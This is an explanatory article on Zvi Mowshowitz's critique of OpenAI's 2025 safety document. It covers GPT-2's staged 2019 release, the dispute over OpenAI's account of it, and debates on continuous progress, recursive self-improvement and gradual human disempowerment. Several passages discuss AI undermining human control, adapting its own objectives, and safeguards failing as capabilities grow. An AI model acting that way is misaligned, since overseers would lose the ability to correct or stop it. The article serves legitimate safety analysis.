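# Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"

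## The dispute in brief, and how GPT-2 was released in 2019

In March 2025 OpenAI set out its approach to AI safety in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The document described artificial general intelligence as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and attributed OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to an older belief that such intelligence would arrive in a sudden jump. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI blog Don't Worry About the Vase, replied in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025) that the document was mostly very good but rested on three unsafe assumptions, and that OpenAI should have drawn a different lesson from GPT-2. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of "rewriting" its history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). OpenAI had held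 GPT-2 back for fear of misuse, released it in steps over nine months, and found no strong evidence of misuse. The parties disagree about whether that finding means the caution was a mistake.

### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Researchers disagree about where its boundary lies, and Mowshowitz doubts that there is a clean one. GPT-2 was far from AGI. It was a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text and can therefore continue a passage a user supplies. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, or parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. The largest models have trillions, according to Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?*.

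In an open-weight release, the developer puts the model's weights online, where anyone can download, run or modify the model, and cannot recall them afterwards. In closed deployment, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and offers the model as a service. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes the tradeoffs. A developer that hosts its model can monitor users for risky behavior, limit their use and revoke their access, but outside researchers learn less about the system. A downloadable model allows deeper research, but misuse is hard to trace and users can more easily remove safety controls. OpenAI released every public version of GPT-2 as a download, then chose closed deployment for its successor, GPT-3.

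Staged release means publishing a family of models in steps, usually the smallest first, with time in between to study the effects. Iterative deployment, the principle OpenAI defended in 2025, means releasing successive AI systems and using what the developer learns from each to make the next one safer. The two overlap, but in a staged release the developer has already built the largest model and is deciding when to release it.

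### The announcement of February 2019

On 14 February 2019, seven OpenAI staff members, including Brundage, announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. They had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, found through links that Reddit users had voted up. The model could continue an opening passage with a page or more of coherent prose. It produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but did worse on technical ones and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

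OpenAI published a much smaller version of GPT-2, the code for generating text from it, and a technical paper. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It warned that people could use the model to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing, and abusive or faked social media posts. These were all things a person might do with the existing model, without AGI.

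OpenAI also had a longer-term motive. It cited its Charter, the statement of principles it had issued the year before, in which it predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing in future, and it suggested that GPT-2 might be an early instance. It believed AI researchers would eventually need norms for deciding what to publish, as researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity already did, and hoped its decision would serve as a case study. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also conceded that other groups could reproduce the model, but it wanted to limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the implications. OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, but it did not promise to release the full model, then or later.

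The phrase "too dangerous to release" became associated with GPT-2 through press coverage, but it does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. The Next Web still used it when the last version came out, in the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

The most striking evidence of how large an advance OpenAI was withholding came from LAMBADA, a test in which a model must predict the last word of a passage that people can complete only with at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of context. GPT-2 scored a perplexity of 8.6, compared with the previous record of 99 and about 1 to 2 for people. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

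Other measures showed a smaller step. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the technical paper on GPT-2, reported that accuracy on the same test rose only from 59 to 63 percent. The perplexity record that GPT-2 beat dated from 2016, and the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI published straight away, also beat it, with a perplexity of 35. On a test built from Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 18.3 to 17.5, and on one large benchmark of shuffled sentences GPT-2 did much worse than earlier systems. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its predecessor, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data. Reusing an existing method made the result easier for others to copy. The scale-up also suggested that more computing power and data would bring further gains, which is a reason to take the model seriously whatever its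 failings.

### The quarrel over withholding the model

The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published a case for each side. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Zhang argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies, because knowing about fallout protects nobody from it, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know what they can do. Zhang's example was Photoshop, which has done little damage even though any teenager can use it, because everyone knows that photographs can be faked. On this view, secrecy about GPT-2 would leave the public less prepared.

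Zhang also doubted that the model was good enough to abuse. In OpenAI's showcase story about a herd of unicorns, the animals have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. The harm from withholding the model seemed more certain to Zhang. Other laboratories might copy the policy, and researchers would lose the means to check one another's results. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, but argued that if OpenAI thought GPT-2 was one, it should commit to a release date.

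In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), Eric Zelikman answered that the danger lay in short comments, produced in any quantity to fake public support, so coherence over a whole page didn't matter. When fake comments flooded the US Federal Communications Commission's inquiry into net neutrality, their near-identical wording exposed them. A language model would vary the wording at almost no cost. Zelikman also rejected the Photoshop comparison, because people use images mostly to support what they write and say, and rely on writing and speech for nearly all communication. If readers could no longer trust that a person had written a comment, just knowing that comments could be faked would not help them much. They would have to give up anonymity or talk only to people they already trusted.

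Zelikman expected someone to reproduce GPT-2 within months even if OpenAI withheld it, and granted that governments and large companies, which had the most to gain from such a tool, could already build their own. The case for withholding it therefore depended on how people used the delay. Lawmakers might make use of it, and researchers could practice deciding whether to withhold a model in a case where mistakes would do little harm.

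The two writers agreed more than their titles suggest. Both expected others to replicate GPT-2 and doubted that secrecy could last. They disagreed about whether knowing about machine-written text protects the public from it, and in early 2019 nobody had evidence either way.

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI first stated a policy of staged release in a May 2019 update to its announcement, along with a plan to share the larger models privately with partners in AI and security research. It explained in a longer report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), that the pauses between versions were meant to leave time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew. Two sets of model sizes appear in the literature because OpenAI at first miscounted the parameters, an error it acknowledged in the notes to its *gpt-2* code.

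| Public release, 2019 | Parameters as first stated | Corrected count | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a first analysis of how to detect them |
| August | 762 million | 774 million | Technical report, model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A model for detecting GPT-2's text |

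In May OpenAI judged the second version riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model, and noted that many groups could already train something similar. Replication became a more important consideration as the year went on. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) a plan to publish a full-size copy on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. He did not release it on that date, and the copy turned out to be significantly weaker than the original. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2.

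That same month, two master's students at Brown University put a full-size replica of GPT-2 online while OpenAI's largest model was still private. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2* (2019), estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. The two students had no previous experience in language modeling. They adapted the code of an existing system, Grover, rebuilt the training data from Reddit links, and reached similar perplexities on most tests. They argued that delaying release depended on replication being difficult, and that they had shown it was not. Their dataset remained in use after the dispute, with about 1.2 million downloads in February 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

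OpenAI had said in February 2019 that others would catch up. It claimed only to be delaying them, and it got about six months, so the researchers who concluded that the replications had made the withholding moot, as MIT Technology Review reported that August, went too far. Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, and the makers of Grover, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, could have ended the delay sooner. OpenAI noted that they instead held back their own large models and adopted staged release. But such a delay depends on restraint across the whole field, because any well-supported pair of students can end it.

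OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019. Other developers had already released larger models, so withholding it would have achieved little. OpenAI said it was completing the staged release to give the field a full test case. It reported the following findings with the release.

Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model, since the version already public was nearly as convincing. The survey did not address the other concern from February, that anyone could cheaply produce such text in bulk.

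The Middlebury Institute of International Studies, which has a center for research on terrorism and extremism, studied how GPT-2 could be deliberately abused. Its researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further on selected material) to represent white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions, and it produced synthetic propaganda for each. This showed that the abuse was possible, but not whether any extremist group had tried it.

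OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but in August OpenAI had said a working system would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. In November it said the detector had to be combined with human judgment and information about where a text came from. Text from larger models was also harder to detect. OpenAI had built the detector on RoBERTa, a Facebook model whose development used the dataset the two Brown students had assembled.

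OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse so far. It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat, and that a determined actor could replicate a model without waiting for its release. The finding covered only the use of the three smaller versions, since OpenAI reported it in the same post that made the largest one public.

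## OpenAI's 2025 account of GPT-2 and the objections to it

More than five years after it released the full GPT-2, OpenAI attributed its original caution about the model to a belief it had since given up. The explanation takes up a few sentences near the start of *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI called a snapshot of its current principles. OpenAI said it was not certain that everything in the document was correct.

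### What OpenAI wrote in March 2025

OpenAI contrasted two pictures of how AGI might arrive. In the discontinuous picture, which it said it used to hold, AI systems solve toy problems until one of them suddenly changes the world. The reasoning seems to be that a company expecting such a jump can learn little about the decisive system by watching earlier ones, so it can only rehearse by treating today's weak system as though it were the dangerous one. It therefore takes more care than the system's abilities seem to require. OpenAI said it took this approach with GPT-2.

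OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this continuous view, a developer can make the next system safe by deploying the current one and learning from it. OpenAI gave this as its reason for adopting iterative deployment, which it expected to improve its understanding of safety and misuse, give society time to adapt, and let people benefit from AI sooner. It concluded that in a continuous world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It wanted to apply the same method to the newest models at the time, which reasoned through a problem in writing before answering.

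OpenAI sorted the possible failures into three kinds. Human misuse is the use of AI in ways that break laws or violate democratic values, such as phishing, scams, censorship and surveillance. Misaligned AI behaves in ways that depart from human values, instructions, goals or intent, for example by undermining human control. Societal disruption is harm from rapid change, such as rising inequality or authoritarian states pulling ahead of democratic ones. All the harms OpenAI had publicly feared from GPT-2 count as misuse, including phishing, which it listed in both 2019 and 2025.

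The rest of the document sets out five principles: embracing uncertainty, defense in depth, methods that scale, human control, and community effort.

### Two versions of the passage on GPT-2

OpenAI revised the passage within a week of publishing it. Mowshowitz quoted the earlier version, and Nolan quoted the revised version in Fortune on 7 March 2025.

| Subject | Earlier text, as Mowshowitz quoted it | Later text |
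|---|---|---|
| Amount of caution | "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" | "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" |
| Place of caution in the argument | Practicing for AGI "leads to" it | "safety lessons come from" it |
| What happened to GPT-2 | "we didn't release the model" | "we initially didn't release the model" |
| Name of the fifth principle | "Shared Responsibility" | "Community effort" |

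Adding "initially" corrected the earlier text, which was misleading because OpenAI did release the full GPT-2 in November 2019. The change to the argument matters more. The earlier text presented excessive caution as a side effect of expecting a jump, while the later text presents it as a way of learning about safety, which makes the 2019 decision look more deliberate. OpenAI also replaced "disproportionate" with the milder "outsized", though both words describe more caution than the model's apparent power called for.

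Brundage's first posts criticized the word "disproportionate", so he was responding to the earlier version. But his main objection applies to both versions, because OpenAI kept the claim that it had held GPT-2 back while expecting AGI to arrive as a jump. OpenAI did not note or explain the revision on the later page.

### Whether OpenAI was rehearsing for a sudden jump

Brundage had been closely involved in deciding how to release GPT-2. According to Nolan, he praised most of the new document but accused OpenAI of rewriting this part of its history. Brundage said none of the caution had rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He described the release as an early case of iterative deployment, in which OpenAI put out the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its care.

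OpenAI's February 2019 announcement mostly supports Brundage on the motive. OpenAI withheld the trained model because of "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and it listed applications that people might use GPT-2 for as it was. OpenAI repeated this reason in 2025, in the same paragraph where it described its old belief in a jump, but worrying about machine-written spam doesn't require any view about how AGI will arrive.

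The idea that the partial release was a rehearsal has better support. OpenAI called the release an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and expected such concerns to grow over time. So it did have later, stronger systems in mind, and Brundage's "none of it" should not be read as denying that.

The fullest recollection of the staff's thinking comes from Jack Clark, who announced GPT-2 with Brundage and five others and later co-founded Anthropic, a rival company. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, recalled that OpenAI had begun research on what became known as scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and to the data and computing power used to train it. The staff therefore also considered the successors that someone could build just by making GPT-2 bigger, so they experimented with the release instead of publishing everything as usual.

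Clark's recollection supports OpenAI's claim that the staff took more care than GPT-2 alone might have deserved, because they were thinking about what would follow it. But it counts against the other half of the claim, because they expected those later systems to come from enlarging the same kind of model, and they had watched performance improve as they went from about 120 million parameters to 1.5 billion. Clark does call the improvements "jumps in capability", but a run of improvements from one model size to the next is much closer to what OpenAI now calls the continuous view than to a leap from toy problems to a transformed world. Clark was writing five years after the events but nine months before OpenAI published its document, so the dispute over that document cannot have influenced the account.

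A rehearsal also doesn't require a belief in a jump. If systems improve step by step, practicing on a weak one is a sensible way to prepare for a somewhat stronger one, and the lessons should carry over better than they would across a jump. Zelikman made a similar argument for practice in 2019.

Brundage wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. The first claim is overstated, and the second is easier to defend. Iterative deployment, as OpenAI described it in 2025, is supposed to improve the next system. But OpenAI adopted staged release only in May 2019, and it had finished the largest GPT-2 model before it published the smallest. What it learned along the way could help it decide whether to publish the largest model, but could not make that model any safer.

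### Whether the caution was a mistake

Mowshowitz accepted iterative deployment for the AI systems of 2025, provided the developer takes proper precautions, but he objected to the lesson OpenAI drew from GPT-2. In his telling, critics demanded that OpenAI publish the full model at once for anyone to download, although it might enable malicious uses and nobody understood what its effects would be. The effects turned out to be "nothing", which makes the worries look silly in hindsight, but he argued that OpenAI could not have known this beforehand. The point of releasing a model gradually, in his view, is to learn its effects while it is still possible to stop.

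Mowshowitz thought the wrong lesson would be dangerous because AI is improving exponentially, so a developer that waits to observe harm, for fear of reacting too early, will react too late. If people remember GPT-2 only as the time OpenAI embarrassed itself, they will be more reluctant to act on the next warning, when the model may be able to do real damage. Mowshowitz wrote that they would need to understand exactly why the decision had been a mistake. That wording concedes that the decision was a mistake, although he defends it elsewhere in the same essay.

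The central point is sound, because whether a precaution was reasonable depends on what people knew when they took it, and a good outcome does not show that the risk was never there. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* attributes a similar argument to Brundage, who said many safety experts had valued the careful approach given the information available at the time. Their approval does not prove that the caution was right, but it does suggest that it was reasonable in 2019.

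Mowshowitz's history is less reliable. Some critics did want the whole model immediately, but Hugh Zhang, who argued publicly for its release, accepted that a short delay might sometimes be wise. Zelikman reported in The Gradient that language-processing researchers mostly objected instead that GPT-2 worked much like models already in print, so much of its improvement came from extra data and computing power. This makes it harder to accept Mowshowitz's description of GPT-2 as a "phase change", by which he means a point where new abilities make earlier precautions fail or no longer fit the threat. OpenAI had reason to suspect that ordinary publication no longer fitted the threat, but the evidence it gathered over the following nine months did not confirm this.

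Mowshowitz also wrote that OpenAI tested GPT-2 while still able to turn it off, but all four versions it published were downloads, which it could not recall. If spammers had begun using the 355-million-parameter model in June 2019, OpenAI could have withheld the next size but could not have done anything about the copies already downloaded. Withholding the largest version gave OpenAI even less control from August, when the two Brown University students put their full-size replica online. In the same essay, Mowshowitz distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment and argues that a developer can responsibly move much faster when the deployment is closed, because it has better options if something goes wrong. GPT-2 was an open deployment by that standard, so its slow pace is easier to justify than the remark about turning it off suggests.

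"Nothing" is also a stronger claim than OpenAI's finding of "no strong evidence" of misuse, which covered only the three smaller versions of GPT-2. The model probably did little harm, but nobody could establish that it did none.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, was among those who thought the caution unreasonable. In 2019 OpenAI held a dinner in San Francisco for university and industry researchers to discuss GPT-2, and Carlini attended as Google's representative to argue against OpenAI's worries. Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, still maintains that those worries were unfounded and that GPT-2 caused "exactly zero damage to anyone", a claim as hard to establish as Mowshowitz's "nothing". But Carlini now thinks this position was right for the wrong reasons. In Carlini's view, GPT-2 was harmless because it was incompetent, and the people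 who warned that tools like it could do harm in future were right to worry about later models. This is close to the understanding Mowshowitz asked for. If GPT-2 was safe because it was incompetent, its record gives no reason to think a competent model would be safe, whether or not progress is continuous.

Clark is more critical of the decision than Brundage or Mowshowitz. Clark wrote that by 2024 every malicious use on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released much later, and with less serious effects than the staff had expected. The most disruptive use was probably filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which the staff had not listed among the malicious uses.

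Clark traced the error to several causes. The staff had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, though few groups had comparable skill and resources. Misuse spread once products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for anyone to use. OpenAI had also offered too little evidence for its warnings. For example, it had compared synthetic news articles with real ones but had run no experiment to support its claim that people would use the model to impersonate others.

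Clark suspected that holding GPT-2 back had been counterproductive, because it provoked other researchers into building and publishing similar models to prove OpenAI wrong. That is a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and the events of 2019 only partly support it. The makers of Grover, one of Clark's examples, held back their own largest model at first. Clark's stronger point is that training GPT-2 cost perhaps $50,000 in 2019 and, by Clark's rough calculation, about $250 five years later. No developer could have kept a technology scarce for long while the cost of training it fell 200-fold. This counts against permanent control, though in 2019 OpenAI had aimed only at a delay.

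None of the errors on Clark's list comes from expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. A forecaster who expects steady progress can also misjudge when a misuse will appear, who will attempt it and how much it will matter. Clark's account therefore supports OpenAI's view that it was too cautious, but not its explanation for that caution.

Clark also concluded that people who can imagine a risk are poor at predicting its timing and severity, and should hesitate before using it to justify restrictions now. Clark had come to doubt proposals such as licenses for AI developers, partly because governments seldom give up powers they have gained. Clark still supported a recommendation from the GPT-2 announcement, that governments monitor the abilities and effects of AI systems, and conceded that significant regulation might prove necessary if models kept improving as expected. Mowshowitz's worry about reacting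 too late to exponential progress applies to that case. Clark's evidence shows that a warning can come years early, but not how anyone could tell at the time that a particular warning was early.

### How GPT-2 bears on later warnings

According to Nolan, Brundage also felt that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof for future concerns in the passage on GPT-2. People who raised concerns would look alarmist and would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acted. Otherwise the company would "just keep shipping". Brundage called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had a similar impression that OpenAI was preparing to justify future actions that might not meet its past safety standards.

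OpenAI stated no such rule, and elsewhere in the document it took the opposite position, writing that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize". It foresaw models whose risks might be unacceptable despite their benefits, and said it might then limit access to trusted users or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. Brundage's complaint, however, was only about one section, and it is partly justified there. GPT-2 is that section's only example of caution, and OpenAI attributes the caution to an outdated belief. The passage gives malicious use as the reason for withholding the model, but omits that OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages and studied the effects.

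AInauten's *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* summarizes a 2026 article in which John Thickstun argued for distrusting OpenAI's warnings about AI. Thickstun argued that when OpenAI loudly proclaims that AI is dangerous, investors hear that it is powerful, which benefits OpenAI. The article's example was OpenAI's February 2019 announcement that GPT-2 was too risky to release.

Some critics in 2019 called OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model a publicity stunt, and OpenAI did give selected news outlets access to a demonstration of it. But OpenAI also conceded at the outset that the decision might be wrong, and later published findings that made the model look less dangerous. These facts don't establish OpenAI's motives. Even if the motive was commercial, the warning could still have been true.

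Critics have found a commercial motive in OpenAI's reassurances too. The Decoder noted that learning from systems already in use suits the company's commercial strategy. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, told Fortune that the 2025 document felt like marketing and was a way to hype AGI. If OpenAI stands to gain both from calling a model dangerous and from calling its release safe, its interests are a reason to check both claims against outside evidence, not to believe the reassurance over the warning.

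## Mowshowitz's objections to the future OpenAI expected

Most of Mowshowitz's essay concerns the future OpenAI was planning for. He wrote that OpenAI had laid out its thinking "crisply and in excellent detail", called its five principles very good, and urged the other leading laboratories to publish similar documents. He thought the document was strong given its assumptions, but he rejected three of them: that AI progress will involve no phase changes, that AI will remain a "mere tool", and that it will not disrupt what he calls "economic normal".

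Mowshowitz described the assumption about phase changes as explicit and the other two as implicit. Even the explicit one is partly his interpretation, because OpenAI wrote that AGI would be one point in a continuous series but not that safeguards would keep working throughout it. OpenAI called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and it planned to keep revising its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to assess dangerous abilities, because particular safety approaches become obsolete.

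### Phase changes

Mowshowitz claims that precautions can fail between one model and the next, not that AI will go overnight from being of little use to improving itself. He expects AI to become far more useful before it improves itself. Besides GPT-2, he lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and Deep Research, a system that searches the web and writes reports, as plausible cases of discontinuous progress. The list is weak evidence for his claim because he names no precaution that failed at any of these releases. He thinks the most important phase changes are still to come.

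He also gives a reason why a small gain in ability could have a large effect. In "o-ring" arguments, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, the weakest part of a process limits the whole. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person an hour. An AI that does nine of them a hundred times faster cuts the job from ten hours to about 65 minutes. If it can also do the tenth that fast, the job takes six minutes. Automating the last step therefore speeds up the work by a larger factor than automating the other nine did, though the AI may have needed only a slight improvement to do it. The person who did that step may also have been the last one able to notice a mistake.

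Mowshowitz applies similar reasoning to deliberative alignment, a safety method in which a model reasons about its developer's written rules before it answers. For now, a more capable model understands and follows the rules better. But he predicts disaster if a very capable model pursues any fixed set of rules hard enough in situations unlike those it was trained on, even if the developer tells it to follow the spirit of the rules. If he is right, the method would at some point work less well as models became more capable. He offers no experiment to support this and does not say how capable the model would have to be.

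Mowshowitz had warned that a developer who waits for visible harm during exponential growth will respond too late. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the "time horizon" of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At about 3.3 doublings a year, a developer who responds a year late faces a time horizon about ten times as long. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives an earlier doubling time of seven months, at which the same delay would have meant a roughly threefold increase.

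| Delay in responding | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 100 times |

In November 2026 the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. Suppose a developer considers a model safe because it cannot do work that would take an expert a month, or about 160 hours. If the trend continued, a model would have an even chance of completing such work about nine months later. The safeguard would fail even though progress had stayed on trend. This is the best version of Mowshowitz's claim because it holds even if progress is as steady as OpenAI expects.

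However, a tenfold longer time horizon does not mean a tenfold increase in danger. The tasks used to measure it are self-contained and well specified, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, while most real work depends on earlier conversations or familiarity with a project. Models also do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

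Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, so a benchmark can't show whether a new model is a large or small improvement. This argument weakens Mowshowitz's list of jumps as much as OpenAI's claim of continuity. METR's trend supports only steady, very fast growth in one kind of ability. Mowshowitz partly agreed that progress was steady. In late 2025, he said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* that recent progress had been on trend without very large jumps, and that he now expected AGI somewhat later.

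### What "continuous" means

OpenAI saw continuous progress as a reason for optimism about learning from each system. On 31 March 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which represents only its author's views. It points out that forecasters usually call progress continuous when it follows the trend they would have predicted from past data. Such progress is predictable but can still be extremely fast, and predicting a dangerous situation doesn't make it safe.

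People often take "continuous" to mean slow and gradual. That reading would explain why OpenAI found continuity reassuring, but the MIRI essay notes that it doesn't fit the rest of the document. OpenAI expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and to change it more than it has changed since the 1500s. The essay concludes that OpenAI had no coherent position and was describing the same transition as both manageable and radical.

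That conclusion is too harsh, because "continuous" can also mean that each system is only a little more capable than the one before. Progress could then be fast over a year while the lessons of one model still applied to the next. The steps would have to stay small, and people would have to learn from each one before the next arrived. A 3.6-month doubling time makes it hard to learn that quickly.

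OpenAI's case is better if AI does much of the learning. If the next system is only slightly stronger, the current one may be able to help test and correct it, and the next can then do the same for its successor. After a large jump, the older system would be too far behind to help. People would also have to check the AI's work, so the plan depends on safety research being easier to judge than to produce. In early results that OpenAI could cite, AI-written critiques had helped people notice flaws, and o1's reasoning had helped improve its own alignment. OpenAI called the larger idea of using AI to align superintelligence "not yet proven". In September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a related argument that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to protect against rogue agents, but that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026).

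The MIRI essay objects that nobody knows how to build an AI that will reliably try to solve the alignment problem. An AI able to solve it might also be able to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how far apart those two levels of ability are. The essay also cites OpenAI's 2023 statement that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, so its techniques at the time would not scale to superintelligence. OpenAI had already described a point where a safeguard fails, which is a phase change in Mowshowitz's sense. Small steps could give developers more chances to notice that point approaching but would not remove it.

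AI may also make the steps larger or more frequent by speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. He wrote that a "naive extrapolation" put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, less than a year away, but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit bottlenecks. Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

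In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) thought the assessment strongly supported the view that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately supported the view that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and extra AI researchers may eventually have too little of it. The doubling seen so far rules out the strongest version of that objection, but not a later bottleneck.

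### AI as a mere tool

Mowshowitz wrote that the biggest crux of the disagreement was whether AI can remain a mere tool. In his account, OpenAI imagined that AI would do what humans direct "indefinitely", with no need to model AIs as independent economic agents. This reading is too strong. OpenAI never used the phrase "mere tool", and it discussed systems that could "autonomously replicate, collaborate, or adapt their objectives". It wanted people to be able to intervene and deactivate capabilities even then, so such systems would be agents that people could switch off. Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that people will have strong reasons not to switch them off.

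Mowshowitz argues that people will turn AIs into agents because an AI that pursues a goal by itself is more useful than one that waits for instructions. A person who approves each action slows the AI down, so companies will remove that person once they no longer improve the result. A company that keeps the person for safety's sake will be slower and more expensive than its competitors, and will face pressure to give in. Other people will hand over authority by accident, for amusement, or because they think AIs should be free. Each handover can make sense to the person making it, but together they leave humans with less and less control. This gradual disempowerment doesn't require any AI to disobey, so he thinks solving alignment would not prevent it.

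A reader of the essay offered automated stock trading as an example. Trading firms took people out of individual trades because people were too slow. But people still control the market, since exchanges can halt trading and regulators write the rules. The same pressure would lead to gradual disempowerment only if it also reached the people who set the rules.

Mowshowitz conceded that AI could in theory remain a tool, though it would then be considerably less useful. He endorsed OpenAI's statement that many solutions would need "complex coordination", but warned that coordination on the necessary scale might be "borderline impossible". He faulted OpenAI for having no plan to withstand the competition that would undermine that coordination.

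Readers of the essay discussed whether AI might need to remain a tool only temporarily. One compared the hope that it would stay a tool to the hope that humanity would choose not to build AI at all, saying that both are technically possible and fail for the same nontechnical reasons. Another replied that developers could keep AI a tool until it had helped them solve the safety problems of more independent systems. This would require a small group of leading developers to coordinate for a limited time, rather than everyone forever. The first reader answered that a pause in development could also be temporary and would be easier to maintain, since it would stop further from the danger and make violations easier to recognize. The second agreed that a pause drew a clearer line but expected that it would have to last longer.

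The more promising version of OpenAI's plan is to keep AI a tool only temporarily. This needs less cooperation than Mowshowitz's argument assumes, but it works only if AI can do the safety research while it is still a tool. If that research requires an AI to set its own direction for long periods, developers would have to lift the restriction to get the research done.

The Next Web reported in 2026 that, by Anthropic's account, Claude was writing 80 percent of its own code. This fits Mowshowitz's prediction that companies will hand over work once AI can do it well. It does not show that Anthropic's staff had lost control, because an AI can write code without deciding what to build.

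Other evidence suggests that people still contribute a good deal, though perhaps less than before. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people decided most of what to do and Claude decided most of how to do it, which is how people would use even a very capable tool. But users with more expertise in a subject got Claude to do more work for each instruction, so knowledgeable supervisors may delegate more. Anthropic also tested how well Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research, compared with a human researcher. The Next Web reported that its score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. If that continues, it will become harder to justify leaving the planning to people.

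### Economic normal

Mowshowitz calls his definition of economic normal "rather forgiving". It requires that private property survives, savings keep their purchasing power, and people keep control over their bodies and their most basic rights. Sunlight, water, oxygen and other necessities must not become much harder or more expensive to get. Growth must not be so fast that ordinary economic intuitions stop applying, and wealth must still offer real protection against events. The world of the 1500s meets this definition, so economic normal could hold even if, as OpenAI forecasts, the world changes more than it has since then.

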